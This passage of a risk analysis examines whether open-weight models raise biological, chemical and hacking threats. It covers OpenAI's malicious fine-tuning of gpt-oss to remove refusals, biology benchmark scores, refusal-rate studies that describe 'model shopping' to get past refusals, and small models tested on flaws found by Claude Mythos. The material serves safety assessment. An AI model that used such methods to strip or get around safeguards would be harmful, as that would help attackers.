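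This inference assumes that people use the weaker model in much the same way. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and those who used models more did not do better at growing cells. A more skilled user might get more out of even an older model. The inference also does not extend to newer models such as Kimi K3 and Beam, which came out after the trial. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory test of either.

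None of these trials directly measures how much more a new closed model helps than an older open-weight one. The control groups had web search, in some cases with AI summaries deliberately blocked, but a real attacker could also download an older open-weight model. A trial could add a third group with such a model. For answering questions and writing plans, where the effects are large, a few dozen people per group might be enough. Trials of laboratory work would need far more people. Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.42-fold benefit over web search, and detecting a benefit of that size from a baseline success rate of 6.6% would take about 1,600 people per group. The difference between two models is probably smaller, which would require even larger groups.

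## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss before release

The biology trials do not show how much a new model adds to the open-weight models that attackers can already download. OpenAI tested this for gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights on August 5, 2025, by testing models rather than people. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with competing models. They concluded that the release might slightly increase attackers' capabilities in biology but would not significantly advance them.

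Earlier developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. That refusal rate is of little use if an attacker can retrain the model. Wallace and colleagues therefore retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might, an approach they call malicious fine-tuning. They made a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They also trained one version further for biology and another for hacking.

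### The assumed attacker

The attacker in this scenario has technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on data-center chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The attacker's budget is similar in scale, so the attacker differs from a developer in expertise at least as much as in money.

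The team compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards, so comparing gpt-oss with o3 helps to show whether it is too dangerous in absolute terms. In biology the team used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to stand in for what an attacker might get by circumventing the hosted model's safeguards. The comparison with the Chinese models shows whether gpt-oss adds to the hazardous capabilities already available in open models.

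### Results in biology

The biology version could browse the web. The table shows how it did against the other models.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published lab procedures) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
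| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Its tests covered knowledge of particular pathogens, general laboratory methods, virology problems and rare specialist expertise.

The tuned model did better than human experts on the long written answers, where the experts scored about 20%, but worse than them at debugging protocols. On ProtocolQA, the expert benchmark was 54%, and no model reached it. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used, changed them so that nobody could find them online, and added errors. Twelve other experts then took the test. The benchmark was the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, and no model reached that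 either.

TroubleshootingBench is the main exception to the finding that gpt-oss added little, because even the version without extra training significantly outscored the other open-weight models tested. It is arguably the test most relevant to laboratory work, but it still consists of written questions, and novices in the laboratory trial gained far less from models than one would expect from such scores.

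The verdict also depended partly on timing, because two new releases raised the baseline before OpenAI made its decision. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, too late for SecureBio's tests, but OpenAI ran its own comparisons and found both competitive with the tuned gpt-oss.

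### Half the biology data

OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether reducing the biology data mattered, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. They trained o4-mini, like gpt-oss, not to refuse, so that refusals would not distort the comparison. The two models did about equally well in biology.

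Wallace and colleagues offer two interpretations of this result: removing the data did not make the model much safer, but an attacker might also gain little by adding it back. They did not test the second, and they list further training on the removed documents among the things that could make gpt-oss more capable.

This result is consistent with the better filtering results that Casper and colleagues describe. Halving a dataset leaves many facts in the remaining half, whereas the developers they describe tried to remove a whole area of knowledge. But even thorough filtering can fail. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in open-weight models trained on DNA and proteins, and that researchers could recover it.

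### Results in hacking

For hacking, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or a cipher to find a hidden piece of text. They then tested it on professional-level challenges it had not been trained on. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, though OpenAI puts the gap between o3 and the tuned version at only three percentage points on the professional challenges when each model had 12 attempts per challenge.

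A harder test used five simulated computer networks in which the model had to chain several steps into a complete attack. No model succeeded on any of the networks without help. Wallace and colleagues report some successes when the models received hints, but OpenAI's model card reports none even with hints.

Training helped less with hacking than with biology because much of the biology gain came from removing refusals and improving browsing. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures happened because the model misjudged time limits, mishandled tools or gave up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. A later open-weight model that is better at long tasks could therefore be better at hacking without any special training.

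The team also estimated how much an attacker could gain through persistence. They fitted this curve to the results:

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)**

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, k is the number of attempts, and α reflects how much each new attempt resembles the earlier ones, with 1 meaning that attempts are independent. For illustration, if p is 5% and attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 27 attempts for a 75% chance of success. If α is 0.5, because the model keeps making the same mistakes, the number rises to about 730. The estimate for gpt-oss was 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

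The hacking study compared gpt-oss only with o3, which leaves a large gap. The study gives evidence about whether gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms, but not about whether it helped hackers more than the Chinese models did. A later section covers how gpt-oss performed on real software flaws.

### Rivals without the extra training

The biology comparison was uneven, because OpenAI tuned its own model and left the rivals as they were. Let G be the score of the tuned gpt-oss, R the score of an untuned rival, and t the number of points that tuning would add to the rival. Then:

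**measured gap = G − R**

**true gap = G − (R + t) = measured gap − t**

Suppose the tuned gpt-oss scores 60, an untuned rival scores 56, and tuning would add five points to the rival. gpt-oss leads by four points in the test, but an attacker who tuned both models would get one point more from the rival. Tuning only gpt-oss therefore overstates how much it added, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little. Wallace and colleagues make the same argument. They also tried to make the comparison more even by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a search product that reportedly runs on a modified DeepSeek R1.

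The argument is less reassuring about open-weight models as a group, because if tuning would have improved the competing models, attackers already had access to more capable models than the scores indicate.

It also doesn't help with the absolute question, where the worry is that OpenAI elicited too little of what gpt-oss can do. The training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were simple, and the team did not try combining several different models. Under OpenAI's own framework, any single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because methods keep improving. "Worst case" in the paper's title is better read as the worst that one well-equipped team managed in the summer of 2025.

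The scores also don't reflect how easy each model is to run or tune, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge they did not measure. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times its size. An equally capable model that is much cheaper to run can add to the risk even though it scores no higher.

### When each release justifies the next

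Suppose every developer may release an open-weight model if it scores at most four points above the best one available, and that the best one scores 50. After n releases, the best score can be

**50 + 4n**

If the models become seriously dangerous at 70, five releases are enough to reach that level, even though each developer can truthfully report that its own model added very little. If the baseline were fixed at 50, the second release would already be eight points above it and would fail the test.

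Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves and recommend considering absolute risk too, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level "even without any clear step change improvements". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls this gradual increase in risk a "boiling frog" effect.

Still, it is reasonable to compare a new model with existing ones. If the model really adds no hazardous capability, withholding it protects nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. One developer's restraint also may not stop open models from becoming more dangerous if others keep releasing them. But decisions that are reasonable individually can add up to a result that none of the developers would have chosen.

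OpenAI replies that it also applied an absolute limit. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the tuned gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in biology or hacking. A limit like the one for biology, which uses a fixed 2021 baseline, would stop the climb in the example above at 70, however small the last step was.

That is a good answer in principle, but outsiders cannot check it well. OpenAI asked three outside reviewers, including the evaluation organization METR, to comment on its methods. METR (2025) considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, which called for clear criteria for what counts as High, only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

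The margin may also have been small. According to METR, o3 was close to the High threshold and had already beaten the expert benchmarks on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. The result therefore depended heavily on ProtocolQA, which tests one skill, finding errors in laboratory procedures. Another reviewer had recommended leaving it out of the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it to avoid leaving a major gap in the tests.

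METR's review was deliberately narrow. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether the release was wise. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or the possibility that a biology company would retrain the model heavily for its own purposes and then publish the new weights.

### Clauses about competitors

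The absolute limit has an exception. Under the framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the company may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the framework. OpenAI did not need the exception for gpt-oss, which it had judged to be below High.

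Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that at least six of the 13 organizations with safety frameworks in October 2025 compared their risks with competitors' in some way. The wording ranged from explicit permission to a brief allusion.

| Company | What the framework provided for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lower safeguards, under the conditions above |
| Anthropic | Lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones, combined with a push for US regulation |
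| Google DeepMind | Possibly weaker security for a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security |
| Meta | "Critical" status only if a catastrophe would not happen without this particular model |
| Microsoft | Assessment of what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Assessment of what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

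Read literally, Meta's test would never apply to the second of two equally dangerous models, because someone could already use the first to cause the catastrophe. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in liability law. A worker gets sick after working in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each owner can argue that better protection in their mine alone would not have prevented the disease, but some courts would hold every owner liable.

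The reasoning behind such clauses also assumes that attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. These assumptions are often wrong. The Grok scandal, for example, showed how much convenience matters. Different models may have different strengths, so an attacker with two unprotected models can sometimes do more than with either alone.

A company would also have to measure a rival's capabilities and safeguards accurately despite having a commercial interest in the result. This is easier when the rival's model is open-weight, since anyone can test the weights. But the company can then easily keep its promise to remain "more protective", because almost any working safeguard is better than refusals that users can remove.

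Such clauses could start a race to the bottom, with the least careful developer setting the standard for everyone. They remain in company policies. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had rewritten the policy earlier in the year, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* expresses concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

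### Assessments of later open-weight models

A comparable assessment of a later model would have to test a version tuned for harm and compare it with the best open-weight models available at the time. Reflection AI's trial of Beam against Kimi K3 did only part of this because it left Beam's refusals in place.

Meta's case shows why such an assessment has to leave out safeguards that an attacker can remove. Meta (2026) reported in July that Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, had reached "high risk" in some areas before the company added several layers of safeguards, which reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta released the model and a month later announced plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Fortune (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg called open releases critical to challenging Chinese open-weight models.

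Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them for each word, and runs on a high-end Apple desktop computer. Safeguards on Meta's servers do not protect downloaded copies, so the reassuring part of the July assessment does not apply to them.

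It is unclear whether developers have published worst-case tests of Meta's Muse Spark Open, Mistral Large 4, Amazon's Ergo or the main Chinese releases. In the European Union, a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must still meet the AI Act's full requirements. The act's exemption for open-source models does not cover those that pose a systemic risk, as The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* explains.

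## Biological and chemical thresholds: which open models have crossed them

OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be below its High threshold in biology. Nineteen days before releasing it, the company had applied the safeguards it requires for High models to ChatGPT Agent, a closed product. Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Open-weight models have improved much since then, and the best of 2026 have probably reached the level of those two systems. This does not show that they can help a novice build a biological weapon, because neither company had shown that its own model could.

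### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic's policy in 2025 matched each model's protections to its capabilities. A model reached the threshold for the stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, if it could "uplift people with basic STEM backgrounds" who tried to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic later said it could "no longer confidently rule out" this ability in its most advanced model. The policy required the stronger protections for any model that had passed the threshold or that the company had not shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests showed it did not.

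OpenAI's threshold was whether a model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was taking a precautionary approach. OpenAI gave the same explanation when it classified GPT-5 as High. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT Agent without comprehensive safeguards.

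The companies made both decisions when their tests could no longer show that a model was safe. Those models may still have been well below T, the real capability threshold.

Anthropic added programs that screen prompts and answers, along with more than 100 security controls meant mainly to prevent theft of the weights. OpenAI used automated systems to flag suspicious requests for expert review. None of these protections carry over to an open-weight model.

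### What outsiders have measured

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026). If the gap was about the same in 2025, an open-weight model matched ChatGPT Agent by around November of that year. But the estimate uses an index of general capabilities and does not measure biology separately. The newsletter also notes that the estimate uses a generous definition of catching up.

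The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, five months after ChatGPT Agent. The rating combines results from many tests into one scale, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task:

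**new odds = old odds × 10^(gain / 400)**

If a model solves half of a set of tasks (odds of 1 to 1), a model that is 400 points better solves about 91% of them (odds of 10 to 1).

A single scale can hide differences between subjects. CAISI ran nine capability tests on GLM-5.2. Only the two science tests include biology, and both mix it with physics and chemistry. The other seven cover hacking, software and mathematics. CAISI also has a private set of sensitive biology questions, but it scores only whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answers are correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the US models and fewer than the other Chinese models.

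SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on biology and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That would put GLM-5.2 ahead of mid-2025 systems. The article is a second-hand account and gives no scores.

Four tests by SecureBio, the nonprofit that also tested gpt-oss, provide more detailed numbers. Reflection AI ran them on 13 open-weight models for its report on Beam, and SecureBio ran them on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

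| Test | Human experts | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology in the laboratory | About 33% | 59% (Kimi K3) | 56% |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | About 31% | 61% (Beam) | 65% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 21% | 56% (GLM-5.2), text only | 52%, including images |
| Rare expert knowledge | About 14% | 48% (Kimi K3) | 53% |

The first three tests give credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones, and the fourth requires written answers. The two virology scores are not comparable, because Reflection AI left out the questions with images. The other three rows are only roughly comparable, because the two organizations used different settings, but the best open-weight models scored close to GPT-5.5 on all three and slightly ahead on one.

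### The missing comparison with mid-2025 models

Neither of the mid-2025 systems seems to have a reliable score on these tests. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the molecular biology questions and more than 90% of the pathogen questions. On the questions it answered, it scored higher than GPT-5.5. It may have answered mostly easy ones, but it may also have been better at biology than its age suggests. If so, open-weight models are closer to it than the comparison with GPT-5.5 implies, and they may not have passed it on every test.

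How an evaluator counts refusals can even change which model comes out ahead. If refusals count as wrong answers, then

**overall score = (1 − refusal rate) × score on the questions answered**

On the test of rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 56% on the rest. Counting refusals as wrong, its overall score is about 47%, just below Kimi K3's 48%. An attacker who got past GPT-5.2's refusals would have the stronger of the two models.

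This problem also affects SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines the organization's biology tests into a single score. The index uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index and appears on a dashboard that, according to SecureBio, covers nine companies and more than three years of models. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports a clear rise across generations, but some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse more. The index is useful for following the trend, but less so for judging whether an open-weight model that answers has as much knowledge as a closed one that refuses.

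The evidence that open models have crossed these thresholds is indirect. GLM-5.2 matches a closed model from December 2025 in general ability, SaferAI places it a few months behind the closed models of 2026 in biology, and several open-weight models score close to GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and perhaps several others have probably reached the level at which Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rule out that a model would give novices serious help.

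### Why passing a test does not show danger

Most of these tests measure an ability that a dangerous model would need, such as finding mistakes in a laboratory procedure. A model that fails probably can't guide a novice through the work, but one that passes may still lack other necessary abilities, so passing doesn't establish that a model is dangerous.

In this example with invented numbers, 20% of new models could give a novice serious help, and 99% of those dangerous models pass a test. Its value depends on how many of the other, harmless models also pass:

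| | Early test | Saturated test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless models that pass | 40% | 95% |
| All models that fail | 48% | 4% |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 0.4% | 5% |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 38% | 21% |

Almost half of all models fail the early test, and failing is strong evidence that a model is safe. Passing raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 38%, which is a reason for concern but far from proof. Once nearly every model passes, the test is saturated, and a pass barely changes the estimate.

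Refusals can also make a fail misleading. Counting Claude Opus 4's refusals as failures would make it look harmless on the pathogen test.

Evaluators can no longer clear any current open-weight model by showing that it scores below experts on that pathogen test. All 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the expert figure, and the lowest scored 48%. One of the 13 was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had judged to be below High even after training it for biology. A model can therefore beat the experts on this test without having crossed OpenAI's threshold, so evaluators need other evidence to tell which models have crossed it.

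The same is happening to tests of practical computer work. ABC-Bench, another SecureBio test, includes a task in which a model divides a long DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and join. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved it every time. In Reflection AI's comparison, three open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, also solved it every time, and 11 of the 13 solved all ten examples when given three attempts. Scores still vary on a harder task, getting a hazardous sequence past DNA suppliers' screening, where the best open-weight score was 46%.

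SecureBio does not conclude that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop, because its tasks cover only a few steps and leave out many technical and logistical barriers. It did check one result in a laboratory. An OpenAI model wrote code for a robot to assemble DNA, and all three runs succeeded with a human assistant present. This shows that some skills carry over from the computer to the laboratory, though only for a step that the robot performed.

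When a test saturates, a developer can write a harder one, pay for a laboratory trial with people, or assume that the model has crossed the threshold. Harder tests may soon saturate too. SecureBio designed a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 68% on it, higher than any human expert had, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Laboratory trials are slow, and the largest so far had too few successes to be conclusive.

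Anthropic and OpenAI chose the third option in 2025. It is much harder for a developer of open-weight models, which has no lasting safeguards to add and can only withhold the weights. This may be one reason such developers prefer to compare their models with others already available. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which it defines as no material expansion of the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Beam could receive that rating even if every model in the comparison were above the 2025 thresholds.

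### How often 52 models refuse

If open-weight models are capable enough to cause concern, it matters whether they answer dangerous questions. *BioTIER*, which SecureBio published in July 2026, measures this with 542 prompts written by 15 experts. Of these, 249 ask for information that could contribute to a catastrophe, and 149 concern legitimate research that could be misused. SecureBio thinks models should refuse both kinds when the request comes from the general public. The other 144 are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much.

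The team ran each prompt ten times on 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates on the 398 high-risk prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b had the highest rate at 47.1%, and GLM-5.2 refused 33.4%.

GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, which is a more extreme result. The two results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks looked more like ordinary research. CAISI found a similar difference in hacking, where GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious questions but none of the practical tasks.

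Newer open-weight models seem to refuse more. In November, Reflection AI reported refusal rates of 77% for Muse Glimmer, 65% for Beam and 61% for gpt-oss-120b on the same prompts. Its figure for gpt-oss-120b is 14 points higher than SecureBio's, presumably because Reflection AI used different settings and AI graders. Subtracting 14 points from the other two as a rough correction gives 63% for Muse Glimmer and about 50% for Beam.

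An attacker doesn't need to remove a model's refusals if another model will answer. SecureBio calls switching to such a model "model shopping" and notes that it requires only knowing which models exist. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts, counting a prompt as answered if the model refused it in six or fewer of ten runs. Using six models raised the total only to 388.

Hosted models' refusal rates can change after release. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 46% in the first round of tests to 74% in July, after Google added filtering outside the model. Over roughly the same period, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67% to 52% and Grok 4.20's from 80% to 68%. A company can therefore improve the safeguards on a model it has already released, but users and regulators can't assume a high refusal rate will last.

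### How much protection closed models still provide

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that the strongest safeguards offer "little practical security" if highly capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available, and cites a lag of around four months. This is the window argument applied to biology. It is largely convincing in the case of a determined novice, who can get help with laboratory problems from a model that scores about as well as GPT-5.5 and often doesn't refuse.

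But BioTIER measures whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct or useful. The paper describes its results as an upper bound on access to information. DeepSeek-V3.1 may answer 95% of the prompts and get many of them wrong, and wrong answers can waste a lot of a novice's time, as they did in the trial with Llama 2. To support the argument, a model must be both permissive and good at biology, and the least cautious model in the study is not necessarily good at biology.

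The lag also differs by subject. Kimi K3's 59% on molecular biology is almost level with the roughly 60% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in June 2026. But GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 20 points on rare expert knowledge, and no model in Reflection AI's November comparison had matched GPT-5.2's December 2025 score on the questions it answered. Differences in grading may explain part of that gap, but it still suggests that safeguards on closed models restrict access to some knowledge, mainly the kind an expert could use.

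Developers have also set their next thresholds around help for experts. *BioTIER* notes that Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had not crossed its threshold for helping experts develop novel biological weapons. If a later closed model crosses that threshold before any open model does, there will be a new period in which only closed models have the capability. SecureBio's experts found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks, though it still needed human judgment.

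Some would-be attackers will also use whatever service they already have, as most fraudsters do, and a monitored service may expose them. This argument is weaker in biology than in fraud, because someone planning a mass killing has a strong reason to avoid being recorded. It also depends on effective safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, while the most cautious models refuse over 90%. A person turned away by Claude could try another closed model before going to the trouble of running an open-weight one.

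### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Anthropic's 2025 threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but most public testing concerns biology. One reason is that pathogens can multiply, so a small release could cause a very large disaster. Chemical weapons don't multiply, so an attacker has to obtain or make enough for the intended harm, which requires precursor chemicals, equipment and a way to handle and disperse the poison without being killed by it.

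What evaluators have measured for chemistry is mostly knowledge. Reflection AI tested Beam and other open-weight models on WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions on topics related to chemical weapons, and reported scores from 58.6% to 78.2%. GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, scored highest, and Beam scored 62.4%. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores 25%, so a rough correction for guessing is

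**share known = (score − 25%) / 75%**

By this measure, GLM-5.3 scores 71% and the lowest-scoring model scores 45%. The questions omit the most sensitive information by design, and none tests whether a model could guide someone through making or using a weapon. The results show that open-weight models have much of the background knowledge, but they don't establish whether any of them has crossed a threshold for chemical weapons. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that developers and government institutes now treat AI-enabled chemical terrorism as a credible concern.

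Materials are an even greater obstacle to nuclear weapons. The basic physics has been public for decades, but a weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are extremely hard to produce, and governments guard them closely. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material with ordinary explosives or by other means, are technically much simpler. Hospitals and industry use suitable sources, so an attacker would mainly have to steal one and survive handling it.

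Public measurements of open-weight models in these two areas are scarce. SecureBio plans to extend BioTIER to chemical, radiological and nuclear topics. Gupta and colleagues found uplift for radiological plans, but they found it with an unreleased model, and someone with a better plan would still need to obtain the radioactive source.

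## Small models tested on the security flaws found by Claude Mythos

Hacking ability is easier to test safely than the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, because researchers can let a model attack a private copy of a real program. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release, citing its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Within days, the security company AISLE reported that small open-weight models could recover much of Mythos Preview's analysis. The small models could often identify flaws in code that someone had already selected for them, but AISLE did not show that they could turn those flaws into working attacks, the area where Mythos Preview improved most.

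A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner doesn't want, such as crash or hand over control of the computer. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of the flaw. A false positive is a reported vulnerability that isn't real. Getting from a large body of code to a working attack usually takes four stages:

1. **Searching:** deciding which parts of the code to examine, among what may be thousands of files.
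2. **Recognizing:** seeing what is wrong in a given piece of code.
3. **Confirming:** establishing that the flaw is real and that an attacker could reach it.
4. **Exploiting:** building something that uses the flaw despite the program's defenses.

### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team searched for security flaws. The team gave the model a program's source code, an isolated computer to run it on, and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Many copies of the model then worked through the files, starting with the highest-rated, and a final copy reviewed each report and discarded trivial ones.

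About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. In FreeBSD, another operating system, Claude Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw that let a stranger take complete control of certain servers. It also wrote a working exploit for it without human help.

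Anthropic reported thousands of other serious vulnerabilities. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so it could not publish the details. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

Anthropic sells access to its models and benefits if customers believe its best model can do things no other model can. Outsiders could check only the few flaws that developers had already patched, so other companies' tests focus on those.

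### AISLE's test on isolated functions

AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities and can run on different companies' models. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system around the model matters more than the model, which is also the argument for buying AISLE's product. The company published the models' full answers, so readers can check them.

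For the FreeBSD flaw, the team gave each model the one function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained it, in a single request with no tools. They also told the models that the function handled data from the network, and which value came from the sender. All eight models found the flaw. The smallest was gpt-oss-20b, the model that ran the PromptLock prototype. It uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

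The OpenBSD flaw is subtler because it depends on how two small mistakes interact. Only gpt-oss-120b recovered the full explanation. Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B had analyzed the FreeBSD flaw well but called the OpenBSD code robust. Even gpt-oss-120b had a substantial hint, because the prompt specified which comparisons in the code to think about.

Fort calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier". In another of the team's tests, more than 25 models judged a harmless code snippet that resembles a common vulnerability. gpt-oss-20b correctly called it safe, but gpt-oss-120b and most of the Anthropic models did not. This shows that a model's size or price is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular task, though one snippet is too little to show that smaller models are better at recognizing safe code.

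Fort wrote that these tests did not measure whether the models could find flaws in a whole codebase. Some coverage was less careful, such as The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, which said that small open models could reproduce most of the analyses Anthropic had showcased.

### False alarms on corrected code

A model that calls every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. After AISLE published its results, a reader named Chase Brower gave gpt-oss-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. All six found the flaw in the original every time. On the corrected code, five reported a flaw at least once, and 12 of the 18 runs were false alarms.

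False alarms matter much more in a search than in a test on one function, because nearly all code is free of the flaw in question. Let b be the share of functions that are vulnerable, s the chance that the model flags a vulnerable one, and f the chance that it flags a safe one. Then:

**share of reports that are real = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))**

Suppose one function in 1,000 is vulnerable and a model flags every vulnerable one (s = 1). With AISLE's false-alarm rate of 12 in 18, a scan of 10,000 functions would produce 10 real reports and 6,660 false ones. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the scan would produce the same 10 real reports and about 100 false ones, few enough for a small team to check.

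The false-positive rate on ordinary code is probably lower than the 12 in 18 in AISLE's test, since a corrected function still looks a lot like the vulnerable one. But *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) also found that a substantial share of open models' reports were false when they scanned whole projects.

gpt-oss-120b was the only model that made no mistakes on either version. Three correct runs are weak evidence of reliability, though. A model with a false-alarm rate of 63% would still get three out of three right about 5% of the time.

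### From one function to a whole file

Ten days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Semgrep published *Needles and haystacks* (2026), a test in which the models had to look through more code. It compared Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Semgrep counts the last two as open-source. Each model had eight attempts at each flaw. A fully correct answer had to name the right function as its main finding and explain the essential parts of the flaw.

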